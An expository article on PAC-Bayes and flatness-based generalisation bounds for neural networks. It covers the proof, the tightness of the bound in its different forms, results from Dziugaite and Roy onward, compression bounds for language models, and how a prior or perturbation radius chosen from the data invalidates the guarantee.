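# PAC-Bayes and flatness-based generalisation bounds: when they hold, and what a wrong perturbation radius does to them

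## What these bounds try to guarantee

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how badly a trained model can perform on data it has not seen. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, carry random noise. They limit the model's expected error on new data to the sum of its training error under that noise and a penalty for how far training has moved the weights from a choice fixed in advance. Flatness-based bounds build on this result by relating performance on new data to how little the training error rises when the weights change slightly. One of them supplies the theory behind sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low training error.

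Every such bound includes a perturbation radius, which is the size of the change. A wrong radius may only loosen the bound, but it can also make the bound false, or true for a different model or kind of data.

### Training loss and risk

Take a model with k weights, collected in a vector w. A loss function ℓ scores the model's output on one example z, with 0 for a perfect answer and higher values for worse ones. Two averages of this score matter:

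L_S(w) = the average of ℓ(w, z) over the n training examples in the set S

L_D(w) = the expected value of ℓ(w, z) on a new example z from the data distribution D

We can compute the training loss L_S(w) from the data, but we can't compute the risk L_D(w) because D is unknown. A bound gives an upper limit on the generalisation gap, which is the difference L_D(w) − L_S(w).

The standard setting makes two assumptions. The first is that the training examples are drawn independently from D and that new examples also come from D. Consecutive frames of one video are not independent, and photographs from a different camera come from a different distribution. The second assumption is that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Classification error satisfies this because a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one 0. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers, has no upper limit, so a bound of this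 kind does not apply to it directly. Without the restriction, a rare example with an enormous loss could dominate the risk without ever appearing in the training set. If the loss has some other upper limit C, dividing it by C restores the scale.

For a single model chosen before anyone looks at the data, these assumptions are enough. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the classical result from Hoeffding's inequality: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

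L_D(w) ≤ L_S(w) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the extra term is about 0.0055, or roughly half a percentage point of error.

This result does not cover a trained model, because training picked its weights for doing well on S. If a million people each guess twenty coin tosses, on average about one of them will get every toss right, but that record is no evidence about the twenty-first toss. The usual fix, which Alquier also sets out, is to make the inequality hold for all the candidates at once. If training chooses among M models, this means replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ), which loosens the bound only modestly when M is small. But a neural network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. With 50,000 examples, the extra term comes to about 19, so the bound is uninformative, since the loss cannot exceed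 1.

### Why a low training loss guarantees little

One might hope that this is just a crude count, and that real networks cannot exploit all those settings. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by training standard image classifiers on a copy of the data in which random labels replaced the true ones. Nothing remained to learn, because the labels no longer had any relation to the images. The networks fitted them anyway, with the same training settings and only a modest increase in training time. The results on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, were as follows for networks trained without data augmentation or weight decay:

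| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer perceptron | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing among ten equally likely classes would score 10 per cent. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels.

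This result shows that a bound cannot explain generalisation using only the architecture, the number of examples and the training error. Such a bound has the same value for both Inception networks in the first row. To hold for the one that memorised, it must allow an error of about 90 per cent, so it must allow as much for the one that learned. A useful bound must also depend on something else about the trained weights. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) finds that networks that perfectly memorise the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen inputs. The training data alone therefore do not determine which function a network ends up computing.

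### Changing the weights slightly

Flatness is one candidate for the missing quantity. A perturbation is a vector ε of small changes, one per weight, which turns w into w + ε. The perturbed training loss is the training loss at the new weights, and it comes in two versions:

average case: the mean of L_S(w + ε) when each entry of ε is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

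worst case: the maximum of L_S(w + ε) over every ε whose Euclidean length is at most ρ

Here σ is the noise scale and ρ is the perturbation radius. Subtracting L_S(w) from either version gives a measure of sharpness. For the chosen σ or ρ, a solution is flat if this rise in loss is small and sharp if it is large. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a point is a ρ-flat minimum only if the loss is exactly zero everywhere within distance ρ of it. The largest such ρ is the point's flatness radius.

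In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) describe an old intuition for why flatness might help generalisation. If the loss surface for new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training surface, a flat minimum should still have low loss after the shift. The PAC-Bayes proof does not rely on this intuition.

Which of two solutions is flatter can depend on whether we measure the average or the worst-case rise in training loss. Near a minimum, the loss curves upwards by different amounts in different directions. For small changes, the average rise is about σ²/2 times the sum of all the curvatures, while the worst-case rise is about ρ²/2 times the largest one. Andriushchenko and colleagues derive both formulas for a more general definition that lets each weight have its own scale. Suppose solution A has curvature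 100 in one direction and none elsewhere, while solution B has curvature 1 in each of a thousand directions. At σ = 0.01, the average rise is 0.005 for A and 0.05 for B, so A looks ten times flatter. At ρ = 0.1, the worst-case rise is 0.5 for A and 0.005 for B, so B looks a hundred times flatter. Away from a minimum, the two measures differ even more, because the slope of the loss drives the worst case but cancels out of the average, as random noise goes downhill as often as uphill.

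### Noise scale and radius are different numbers

It is easy to treat σ and ρ as two names for "how much the weights move". They measure different things: σ is the typical change to one weight, and ρ limits the length of the whole vector of changes. The squared length of Gaussian noise is a sum of k independent squares, each with mean σ², so its mean is kσ² and

typical length of ε ≈ σ√k

When k is large, the length of the noise vector is almost always close to σ√k. It varies from draw to draw by only about 0.7σ, however many weights there are, so nearly all the perturbed weight vectors lie in a thin shell of that radius around w.

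For the small Inception network above, √k is about 1,284. Noise with σ = 0.01 moves its weights a total distance of about 12.8, while a radius of 0.05 corresponds to noise with σ of about 0.00004. Using a value from one definition in the other without converting it therefore changes the size of the perturbation by a factor of more than 1,000. This mistake is easy to make because the two definitions can share a symbol. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, use ρ for both the standard deviation per weight in the average case and the maximum length in the worst case.

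The average and worst-case losses can still differ when the random noise and the worst-case perturbation have the same length. Suppose solution A has a million weights and the noise has a typical length of 0.1, so σ = 0.0001. The average rise in loss is then 0.0000005, while the worst-case rise at the same distance is 0.5, because random noise in a million dimensions almost never points along the one steep direction.

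### True bounds that are of no use

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a proof that it is at most 19 is correct but rules nothing out. Such bounds are called vacuous. They are common for neural networks, and for a long time it was unclear whether large networks had any nonvacuous ones. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, found some by adjusting the weights and the noise on each weight to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. Their task was to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. For a network with about 471,000 weights, the bound on the error of the noisy network was 0.161, and the measured error on test data was 0.034. With random labels, the true error was about one half and the penalty term alone was 1.352, so the bound was vacuous, as one would hope.

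So the bound separates learning from memorising, which a count of weights cannot do, but it is nearly five times too high. Held-out data is better for measuring how well this model performs, and gave Dziugaite and Roy upper limits of around 3 per cent. A bound from the training data is useful for finding out which property of the weights explains good performance on new data.

### Where the idea came from

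The early arguments were about message length. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who must transmit a network's weights, together with its remaining errors on the training data, in as few bits as possible. A weight that tolerates noise takes fewer bits because it can be sent less precisely. They showed that the number of bits it needs equals the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the posterior (the distribution of the noisy weight after training) and a prior on which sender and receiver have agreed. If both are Gaussians with the same centre and the prior has standard deviation 1, narrowing the posterior's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 adds about 3.3 bits per weight. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave the idea a geometric form in *Simplifying Neural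 Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), with an algorithm that looks for the largest box around the weights within which the training error stays tolerable. On a noisy problem with 200 training points, the error rates of ten ordinary networks exceeded the unavoidable 9.27 per cent by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, compared with 0.00 to 0.25 for ten networks trained with the new algorithm. Their longer article, *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant.

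These arguments gave reasons to expect less overfitting, but no guarantee that would hold for a stated share of training sets. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson took a step towards one in 1997 with a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator. McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999) then proved guarantees that hold for any prior, even one that describes the world badly. For a list of candidate models, the result replaces the ln M of the counting argument with ln(1/P(w)), where P(w) is the prior probability of the chosen model. This term is the model's description length, so a model with a short description has a small penalty. The result for lists does not cover continuous weights, because any exact setting then has probability zero and an infinite description length. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) dealt with this by bounding the average risk over a posterior distribution, with the KL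 divergence as the penalty, the same quantity that Hinton and van Camp had found by counting bits. McAllester's *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (2003) gives a simpler and stronger version.

According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), flatness matters to the bound because the posterior around a flat minimum can be wide and still have low expected loss, and a wide posterior makes the bound tighter. The same review calls the relationship between flatness and generalisation subtle. Part of the difficulty is that McAllester's theorem concerns an average over noisy weights, while users normally deploy one fixed set of weights and SAM works with the worst case within a radius. To bridge these differences, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) also assumes that adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not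 lower the risk.

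## How perturbed training loss becomes a limit on risk

Counting candidate models gives a vacuous bound for a neural network. McAllester's theorem avoids the count by comparing two distributions over weights, a prior P chosen before seeing the training data and a posterior Q that may depend on the data in any way. Here Q is usually Gaussian noise around the trained weights. E_Q[L_S] is the training loss averaged over weights drawn from Q, and E_Q[L_D] is the risk averaged in the same way. With Gaussian noise, E_Q[L_S] is the average-case perturbed training loss.

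The penalty depends on the KL divergence of Q from P,

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln( q(w) / p(w) ) ]

where q and p are the densities of the two distributions. It is zero when Q and P are identical, and it grows as Q concentrates on weights that were unlikely under P.

### The proof

Alquier gives a short proof of a version due to Olivier Catoni. It starts with a single model. Fix the weights w and a positive number λ before seeing any data. Over all possible training sets the gap L_D(w) − L_S(w) averages to zero, and Hoeffding's lemma limits how often it can be large:

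E_S[ exp( λ(L_D(w) − L_S(w)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ² / 8n )

Here E_S is the average over training sets. The exponential weights large positive gaps very heavily, so its average can be small only if such gaps are rare. The lemma needs both standard assumptions. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so one example contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²/8n²), and the examples are independent, so the n factors multiply.

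The inequality holds for every w, so it also holds on average when w comes from the prior. Call that average Z:

Z = E_P[ exp( λ(L_D(w) − L_S(w)) ) ], and E_S[Z] ≤ exp( λ² / 8n )

This step swaps the order of two averages, one over weights and one over training sets. The swap is valid only because the prior P does not depend on the training set S. A prior chosen after seeing the data could favour weights whose training loss is misleadingly low.

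Next comes Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So for at least a share 1 − δ of training sets,

Z ≤ exp( λ² / 8n ) / δ

Z does not depend on Q, so a single failure event, with probability at most δ, covers every posterior. Outside that event, the bound holds for whichever Q training produces.

The last ingredient carries the result from the prior to the posterior. For any function φ of the weights with a finite average on the right-hand side, the change-of-measure inequality is

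E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[ exp φ ]

We can check the inequality by moving the KL term to the left side, which becomes E_Q[ ln( exp(φ) · p/q ) ]. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the left side is at most ln E_Q[ exp(φ) · p/q ]. The average in that expression is at most the average of exp(φ) under P.

Suppose there are two models, A with φ = 0 and B with φ = 2, and the prior gives each a probability of one half. If Q puts all its probability on B, the left side is 2. On the right, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the log of the prior mean of e^φ is about 1.43, for a total of about 2.13. The two sides are equal when Q gives B a probability of about 0.88.

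Now set φ = λ(L_D − L_S), so that E_P[exp φ] is Z, insert the limit on Z and divide by λ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, for every posterior Q,

E_Q[L_D] ≤ E_Q[L_S] + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ

The left side of the bound is the risk of a randomised predictor, which draws fresh weights from Q for each prediction. The proof does not cover the risk of the unperturbed weights at the centre of the noise.

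### Three forms of the bound

In the form just derived, a larger λ raises λ/(8n) and lowers the term after it. Their sum is smallest at λ = √( 8n(KL + ln(1/δ)) ), where it equals √( (KL + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ). This is the bound for a single model with the KL divergence added inside the root. The KL divergence is known only after training, but λ must be chosen beforehand. One can try several values of λ from a list drawn up in advance, which makes the logarithm slightly larger.

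McAllester's square-root form has no λ. With the smaller constants of later proofs, it is

E_Q[L_D] ≤ E_Q[L_S] + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / 2n )

The form due to John Langford and Matthias Seeger is tighter. It treats the training loss q and the risk p as the probabilities of two biased coins and limits the divergence between them:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

kl( E_Q[L_S] ‖ E_Q[L_D] ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

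The limit on the risk is the largest p that satisfies this inequality. There is no simple formula for it, but a computer finds it in a few steps of Newton's method. For 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of 1,000, the two forms compare as follows:

| Perturbed training loss | Limit on risk, square-root form | Limit on risk, Langford–Seeger form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.106 |
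| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

The Langford–Seeger form is never worse, because kl(q‖p) is always at least 2(p − q)². The gain is large when the perturbed training loss is close to zero, because the penalty then shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. This matters for neural networks, which often fit their training data almost perfectly. When the loss is near one half, the gain almost disappears.

The Langford–Seeger form is the best choice for computing a final number. The square-root form is easier to read and is also useful during optimisation. As Dziugaite and Roy point out, it still has a useful slope when the limit exceeds 1, whereas the Langford–Seeger limit stays at 1 and has no slope for an optimiser to follow. The λ form is the most convenient for theory, because its right-hand side is simple enough to give an explicit formula for the best possible posterior, whose density is proportional to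 p(w) · exp(−λL_S(w)).

A cleverer inequality would probably improve the limit only slightly. Alquier describes work on whether another way of comparing q with p could improve on the Langford–Seeger form. Apparently none gives a smaller limit on average, apart from the minor term ln(2√n). Large improvements have to come from a smaller KL divergence, which means a better choice of P and Q.

### Gaussian noise turns the penalty into a distance

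Let the posterior be Gaussian noise of scale σ around the trained weights w, and let the prior be Gaussian noise of the same scale around a starting point w0, such as the weights before training. At a perturbed point w + ε, the logarithm of q/p is

( ‖w + ε − w0‖² − ‖ε‖² ) / 2σ² = ( ‖w − w0‖² + 2ε·(w − w0) ) / 2σ²

The noise averages to zero, so the last term vanishes and

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w0‖² / (2σ²)

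The KL divergence is half the squared distance that training moved the weights, with distance measured in units of the noise scale. The number of weights k does not appear explicitly, but it can still matter indirectly, because training may move a larger network's weights further or the network may be more sensitive to noise.

This simple result depends on equal noise scales. If the posterior's standard deviation is r times the prior's, and σ is the prior's, the general formula adds

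(k/2) · ( r² − 1 − ln r² )

which does grow with the number of weights. For the small Inception network with about 1.65 million weights, r = 0.5 adds roughly 525,000 to the KL divergence. With 50,000 examples the square-root penalty is then above 2, so the bound is vacuous however little the weights have moved. Even a mismatch of 1 per cent adds about 165. The prior's scale therefore has to be nearly right, although it must not depend freely on the data, and Dziugaite and Roy deal with this by choosing it from a preset grid.

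With equal scales, σ has opposite effects on two parts of the bound. More noise usually raises the perturbed training loss around a good solution. It also lowers the KL divergence, because the two Gaussian clouds overlap more. Near a minimum the rise in loss is about σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures, also called the trace of the Hessian. Leaving aside terms that depend on neither w nor σ, the quantity to keep small is

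L_S(w) + (σ²/2) · trace + ‖w − w0‖² / (2λσ²)

A flatter solution has a smaller trace, which allows more noise. But flatness alone does not give a good bound, since a flat solution very far from w0 can have a large KL divergence.

The distance term resembles weight decay, which adds (α/2)‖w‖² to the training loss to keep the weights small. The two terms are identical when w0 = 0 and α = 1/(λσ²). However, the PAC-Bayes penalty measures distance from w0, which need not be zero, and it is added to the perturbed training loss. Weight decay is added to the loss at w itself, so that objective does not directly reward flatness. The bound holds however the weights were found, and minimising its right-hand side is one way to find weights for which the limit is low.

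### A worked example

This example uses 50,000 training examples, λ = 20,000, δ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.002. Training has moved the weights a distance of 2. The loss is quadratic in the region the noise reaches, and the trace of its Hessian is 50.

| Part of the bound | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in training loss from noise | 0.002 × 50 / 2 | 0.05 |
| λ/(8n) | 20,000 / 400,000 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence divided by λ | (2² / 0.004) / 20,000 | 0.05 |
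| ln(1/δ) divided by λ | 3.0 / 20,000 | 0.00015 |

The risk of the noisy model is therefore at most about 0.15 above the training loss at w. If that loss is 0.02, the risk is at most about 0.17.

The noise scale here is about 0.045, so the trained weights lie some 45 noise scales from the starting point. The KL divergence is half of 45 squared, or roughly 1,000. The best λ for this value would be about 20,030, which is close to the chosen one. Lowering the failure probability δ from 0.05 to one in a million would raise the limit by only about 0.0005, so δ matters little compared with the KL divergence.

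If the training loss at w is zero, this example matches the middle row of the earlier table, with a perturbed training loss of 0.05. The Langford–Seeger form then reduces the limit from 0.15 to 0.106 for the same model and noise, so some of the looseness comes from the inequality. The rest depends on the curvature and the distance, which are properties of the solution.

### The first nonvacuous bounds for large networks

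Dziugaite and Roy computed their 2017 bounds using this recipe, with one important addition. Langford and Rich Caruana had already applied PAC-Bayes bounds to networks with only two hidden units. They increased the noise on each weight separately until the training error rose by about one percentage point. This works poorly in a large network because many weights have almost no effect on their own, so their separate sensitivities are a poor guide to how much noise the whole network can take.

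Dziugaite and Roy instead optimised the weights and all the noise scales together, starting from networks trained in the ordinary way on the two-class digit task. They minimised the square-root form of the bound. Because classification error has no useful gradient, they replaced it with a smooth loss that is never lower than classification error. After 200,000 steps they switched back to classification error, estimated the noisy training error from 150,000 draws of the weights, and computed the final bounds with the Langford–Seeger form. These bounds hold with probability at least 0.965.

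For six networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 0.161 to 0.223, while the measured test errors of the noisy networks ranged from 0.032 to 0.035. The bounds rose only moderately with network size. The largest network had five times as many weights as the one with the lowest bound, and its bound was about 40 per cent higher.

Optimisation worked by making the posterior much broader, which raised the training error slightly. In the network with the lowest bound, the training error was 0.001 after ordinary training and 0.028 for the noisy version, and the KL divergence ended at 5,144. The same architecture trained on random labels had a KL divergence of 201,131, about 39 times as high, and its noisy training error was still 0.11. Fitting random labels evidently required weights that were further from the starting point and more sensitive to noise.

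Dziugaite and Roy also got much better bounds by centring the prior on the random weights from which training had started, instead of on zero, the natural choice. Reordering the hidden units of a network changes its weights without changing its predictions. Random initialisation sets one ordering, and if training mostly keeps it, the initial weights are closer to the trained ones than zero is.

### Tighter bounds through data-dependent priors

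If the distance from w0 makes the bound loose, an obvious remedy is to choose a better w0. Seeger had proposed splitting the data, using one part to determine the prior and only the other to compute the bound. The proof still works because the prior is chosen without the examples used in the bound.

Suppose we use half the data in the worked example to choose the prior, and this reduces the distance from 2 to 1. The KL divergence falls from 1,000 to 250. Although only 25,000 examples remain for the bound, the square-root penalty drops from 0.100 to 0.072.

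Alquier reports that in 2021 María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used noisy networks and a prior of this kind to obtain a bound of 0.0279 on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, where the test error was about 0.02. The bound is far tighter than those of 2017 and close to what a held-out test set can offer. But part of the explanation for the good performance now lies in the prior. The small KL divergence shows that the second part of the data changed the weights little, though it does not show why the weights learned from the first part were good.

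More recent results for image classifiers have not clearly improved on that figure. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports certificates, meaning computed upper limits on the error, of 8.8 to 10.3 per cent on MNIST. Its deep convolutional networks had a measured test error of 0.8 to 1.0 per cent. The paper's bound does not depend on the number of weights, because its prior is over data distributions instead of weights. In its experiments, the classical bounds based on weight noise become vacuous from about 100,000 weights. This failure is specific to those bounds, since Dziugaite and Roy obtained nonvacuous ones for networks with over two million weights by optimising the posterior.

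*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) instead bounds the risk of the unmodified trained network. According to *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), this approach relies on a partition of the data chosen in advance and needs neither noise nor compression.

*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent match between a flatness-based bound and actual performance. It covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of examples. In the paper's tests, smaller batches reduced the true generalisation gap but increased an earlier bound of this type. The paper's own bound uses more imaginary noise in directions where the loss is flat. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, this bound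 follows the true gap and is only a few percentage points too high.

This result limits the average gap over repeated draws of the training set, not the gap for a given share of training sets. It also includes the curvature of the loss on the data distribution, which cannot be determined from the training data alone. A user therefore could not compute the limit from one training set and apply it to one model, so it is not a certificate in the sense used above. It is still good evidence that flatness in the right directions is related to generalisation.

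### Compression gives the strongest results for language models

For large language models, the bounds that give useful numbers in 2025 and 2026 rely mainly on compression. They use the same theorem, but Q puts all its probability on one model, so there is no noise. The KL divergence is then the model's description length, as in McAllester's result for lists of models, and a description of b bits contributes about 0.69b. That result does not cover continuous weights, so the weights must first be rounded to a few allowed values (quantisation).

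Rounding the weights plays much the same role as adding noise to them. Coarser rounding shortens the description and lowers the penalty, but it can raise the training loss. If small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, coarser rounding should be possible without raising it much, so flatness can help here too, although the bound contains no σ or ρ.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to safety judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. The judges have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. Only the fine-tuning needs a description, because the pre-trained model is fixed in advance and can be part of the prior. In the most compact versions, fine-tuning learns a few numbers per layer and rounds them all using a single shared scale. For one judge with 8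 billion weights, the whole change can fit in as few as 80 bits.

On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labelled prompts and answers, the compact judges had certified error rates between 0.169 and 0.226. The bounds for LoRA, a standard method that trains small matrices added to a frozen model, were vacuous. Describing a LoRA judge took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, always more than the number of examples. But the compact judges were less accurate, with test error 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's. Lamb and colleagues found that most of this loss came from training so few numbers, and little from rounding.

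They also obtained nonvacuous bounds with only 792 examples. On average, rounding to 2 bits per number gave the tightest bounds for the two small datasets. Rounding to 4 bits was best for the two large ones, where the penalty per bit is small enough to justify the extra precision.

Zhu, Alur and Kang studied a different kind of fine-tuning in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training a model with 4 billion weights on problems whose answers a program can check. A language model normally picks its words at random, so the same weights can give a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Zhu and colleagues wrote this randomness as a noise variable that does not depend on the weights, which let them apply a compression bound to the average result.

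The method first trains a teacher without tight limits on size, then trains a very compact student to imitate it. The bound still applies because it depends on the final model, not on how it was found. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the student's measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 per cent above the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning. Without the teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15 per cent lower on average. Ordinary LoRA on the same model again gave vacuous bounds.

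These fine-tuning results are tight partly because they leave most of the model out of the description. This is valid only if the pre-trained model does not depend on the examples used for the bound, a condition that fails if those examples come from a public benchmark that was in the pre-training data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* also points out that the guarantee covers the compressed model and not necessarily the original. This is not a problem for the judges as long as the compressed version is the one in use.

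Pre-training is harder to bound because the description must include every weight. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights. In their illustration, a model has 20 training tokens (words or parts of words) per weight and 3 bits per weight after rounding. Its training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the bound is about 1.8 nats higher, at 3.8. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11, so the bound is informative, though it is nearly twice the training loss.

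Tokens in a text are not independent, so Finzi and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's lemma with an inequality for dependent sequences. Their bound limits the loss when each token is drawn again with the preceding text held fixed. This is narrower than the risk L_D, since it does not directly cover entirely new documents. The bound implies that the generalisation gap should shrink as models and datasets grow together, because larger models lose less from rounding and their loss varies less from token to token.

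A shorter description would tighten such a bound considerably. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) provides one by describing how to train the model instead of listing its weights. A student model generates candidate training texts, a teacher selects among them, and the description records only the selections. Anyone with the same starting model and random numbers can use those selections to repeat the training. Each selection takes few bits when the teacher's and student's predictions are similar, however many weights the student has. For models trained with the usual balance of model size and training data, the whole description takes close to 1 bit per weight.

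Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for pre-trained language models with billions of weights. These are better than the bounds from 4-bit rounding, even if rounding is assumed to cause no error. As a rough guide, going from 3 bits to 1 bit per weight in the earlier illustration would reduce its largest term from about 1.2 nats to about 0.4.

Ignoring differences between weights that don't change predictions could also tighten bounds based on weight noise. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) proves that the KL divergence splits exactly into two parts. One measures how far the posterior's predictions have moved from the prior's. The other comes from differences between sets of weights that make identical predictions, and it increases the penalty without affecting the risk.

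The hidden units in a single layer of 600 can be ordered in 600 factorial ways, a number whose logarithm is about 3,240. If the prior treats all orderings alike, accounting for them could reduce the KL divergence by at most that amount. Dziugaite and Roy considered such a correction in 2017 but found no practical way to compute it for so many orderings.

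## What "with probability 1 − δ" covers

PAC-Bayes bounds let training choose the posterior freely, but the proof needs the prior, λ and δ before anyone sees the data. Dziugaite and Roy state the theorem in an order that makes this clear:

for every data distribution D, number of examples n, prior P and failure probability δ,

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set S,

for every posterior Q, the bound holds.

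Everything in the first line must be the same for every training set S. Only Q, which comes after the probability, may depend on S.

The bound holds for any data distribution D, so a user does not need to know D to apply it. But D determines which training sets make the bound fail, and without knowing D, a user cannot tell by looking at a training set whether it is one of them.

The theorem is useful because "for all Q" comes after "with probability 1 − δ", so the bound holds for every posterior Q at once. A user can train a hundred networks with different learning rates and keep the one with the lowest bound, without correcting for the selection, as long as all of them share one prior. If "for all Q" came first, the bound could fail on a different 5 per cent of training sets for each posterior, and the theorem would not cover a network chosen for its low training loss.

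The six networks in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments have different architectures, so each needs its own prior. Each bound holds with probability at least 0.965, but the probability that all six hold could be as low as 0.79.

| Quantity | May it depend on the training set? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior Q, including its centre and noise scales | Yes | The bound holds for all posteriors at once |
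| Prior P, including its centre and noise scale | No | The proof averages over training sets for one fixed P |
| Noise scale σ, if prior and posterior share it | No | It is part of the prior |
| Radius ρ, if the proof uses it to set the prior's scale | No | It is part of the prior |
| λ in Catoni's form | No | The limit on Z is for a single λ |
| Failure probability δ | No | It sets the threshold in Markov's inequality |

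The perturbation radius ρ can enter through training or through the bound itself. If someone trains with SAM at six different radii and evaluates every result under the same prior, the radii affect only Q, and the bound needs no correction for the search. If the bound itself contains ρ, choosing ρ by looking at the training data changes the prior, so the user must correct the bound for that choice.

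For a standard bound, even the sample size n must be fixed before seeing the data. If someone keeps collecting examples until the bound looks good, n depends on the data. *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) allows for this with bounds that hold for all sample sizes and all posteriors at once.

### A prior that has seen the data

Suppose someone trains a network and afterwards sets P equal to Q, so that the KL divergence is zero. One common version of the square-root bound has the penalty √( (KL + ln(n/δ)) / 2(n − 1) ), which then equals 0.012 for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. The version in the previous section, which has smaller constants, gives 0.0095.

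Suppose the labels are random, with two equally likely classes, and the network memorises them. If the noise is small enough, the noisy network still gets every training label right, so the supposed limit on its error is 1.2 per cent, but its true error is 50 per cent. The bound should fail on at most 5 per cent of training sets, but here it fails on all of them.

The proof fails at the step that averages Z over training sets. With λ = 20,000 and a fixed prior, that average is at most exp(1,000). If the prior P is instead set equal to the posterior Q, the gap between risk and training loss is one half for every training set, so Z is about exp(10,000).

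In Dziugaite and Roy's random-label experiment, the KL divergence between Q and a valid prior P made the bound vacuous. Setting P = Q would have given an error bound of about 0.12, even though the network misclassified about half of new images.

### Paying for a choice of prior or radius

Most real mistakes are milder than setting P = Q, such as adjusting only the prior's noise scale, or trying several radii and reporting the best. The standard fix is a union bound, which says that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. The user lists K priors in advance and applies the theorem to each with failure probability δ/K. All K bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user may pick the best one after training. This adds ln K to the logarithmic term.

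Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, needed this repair when they compared more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation on over 10,000 image classifiers. For each network they looked for the largest σ that kept the noisy training error at or below 10 per cent. The same σ set the prior's scale. Because they searched fewer than 20,000 predefined values, the logarithmic term grew by about 10. (The printed formula has σ in place of δ inside the logarithm and omits the division by n − 1.)

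Tuning a bound's radius ρ over six values adds only ln 6, or about 1.8. For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root penalty changes as follows:

| Values searched | Added to the logarithmic term | Penalty if KL = 0 | Penalty if KL = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0095 | 0.1005 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.0104 | 0.1005 |
| 20,000 | 9.9 | 0.0138 | 0.1009 |

For a typical neural network bound the search is nearly free, so there is little excuse for leaving out its cost.

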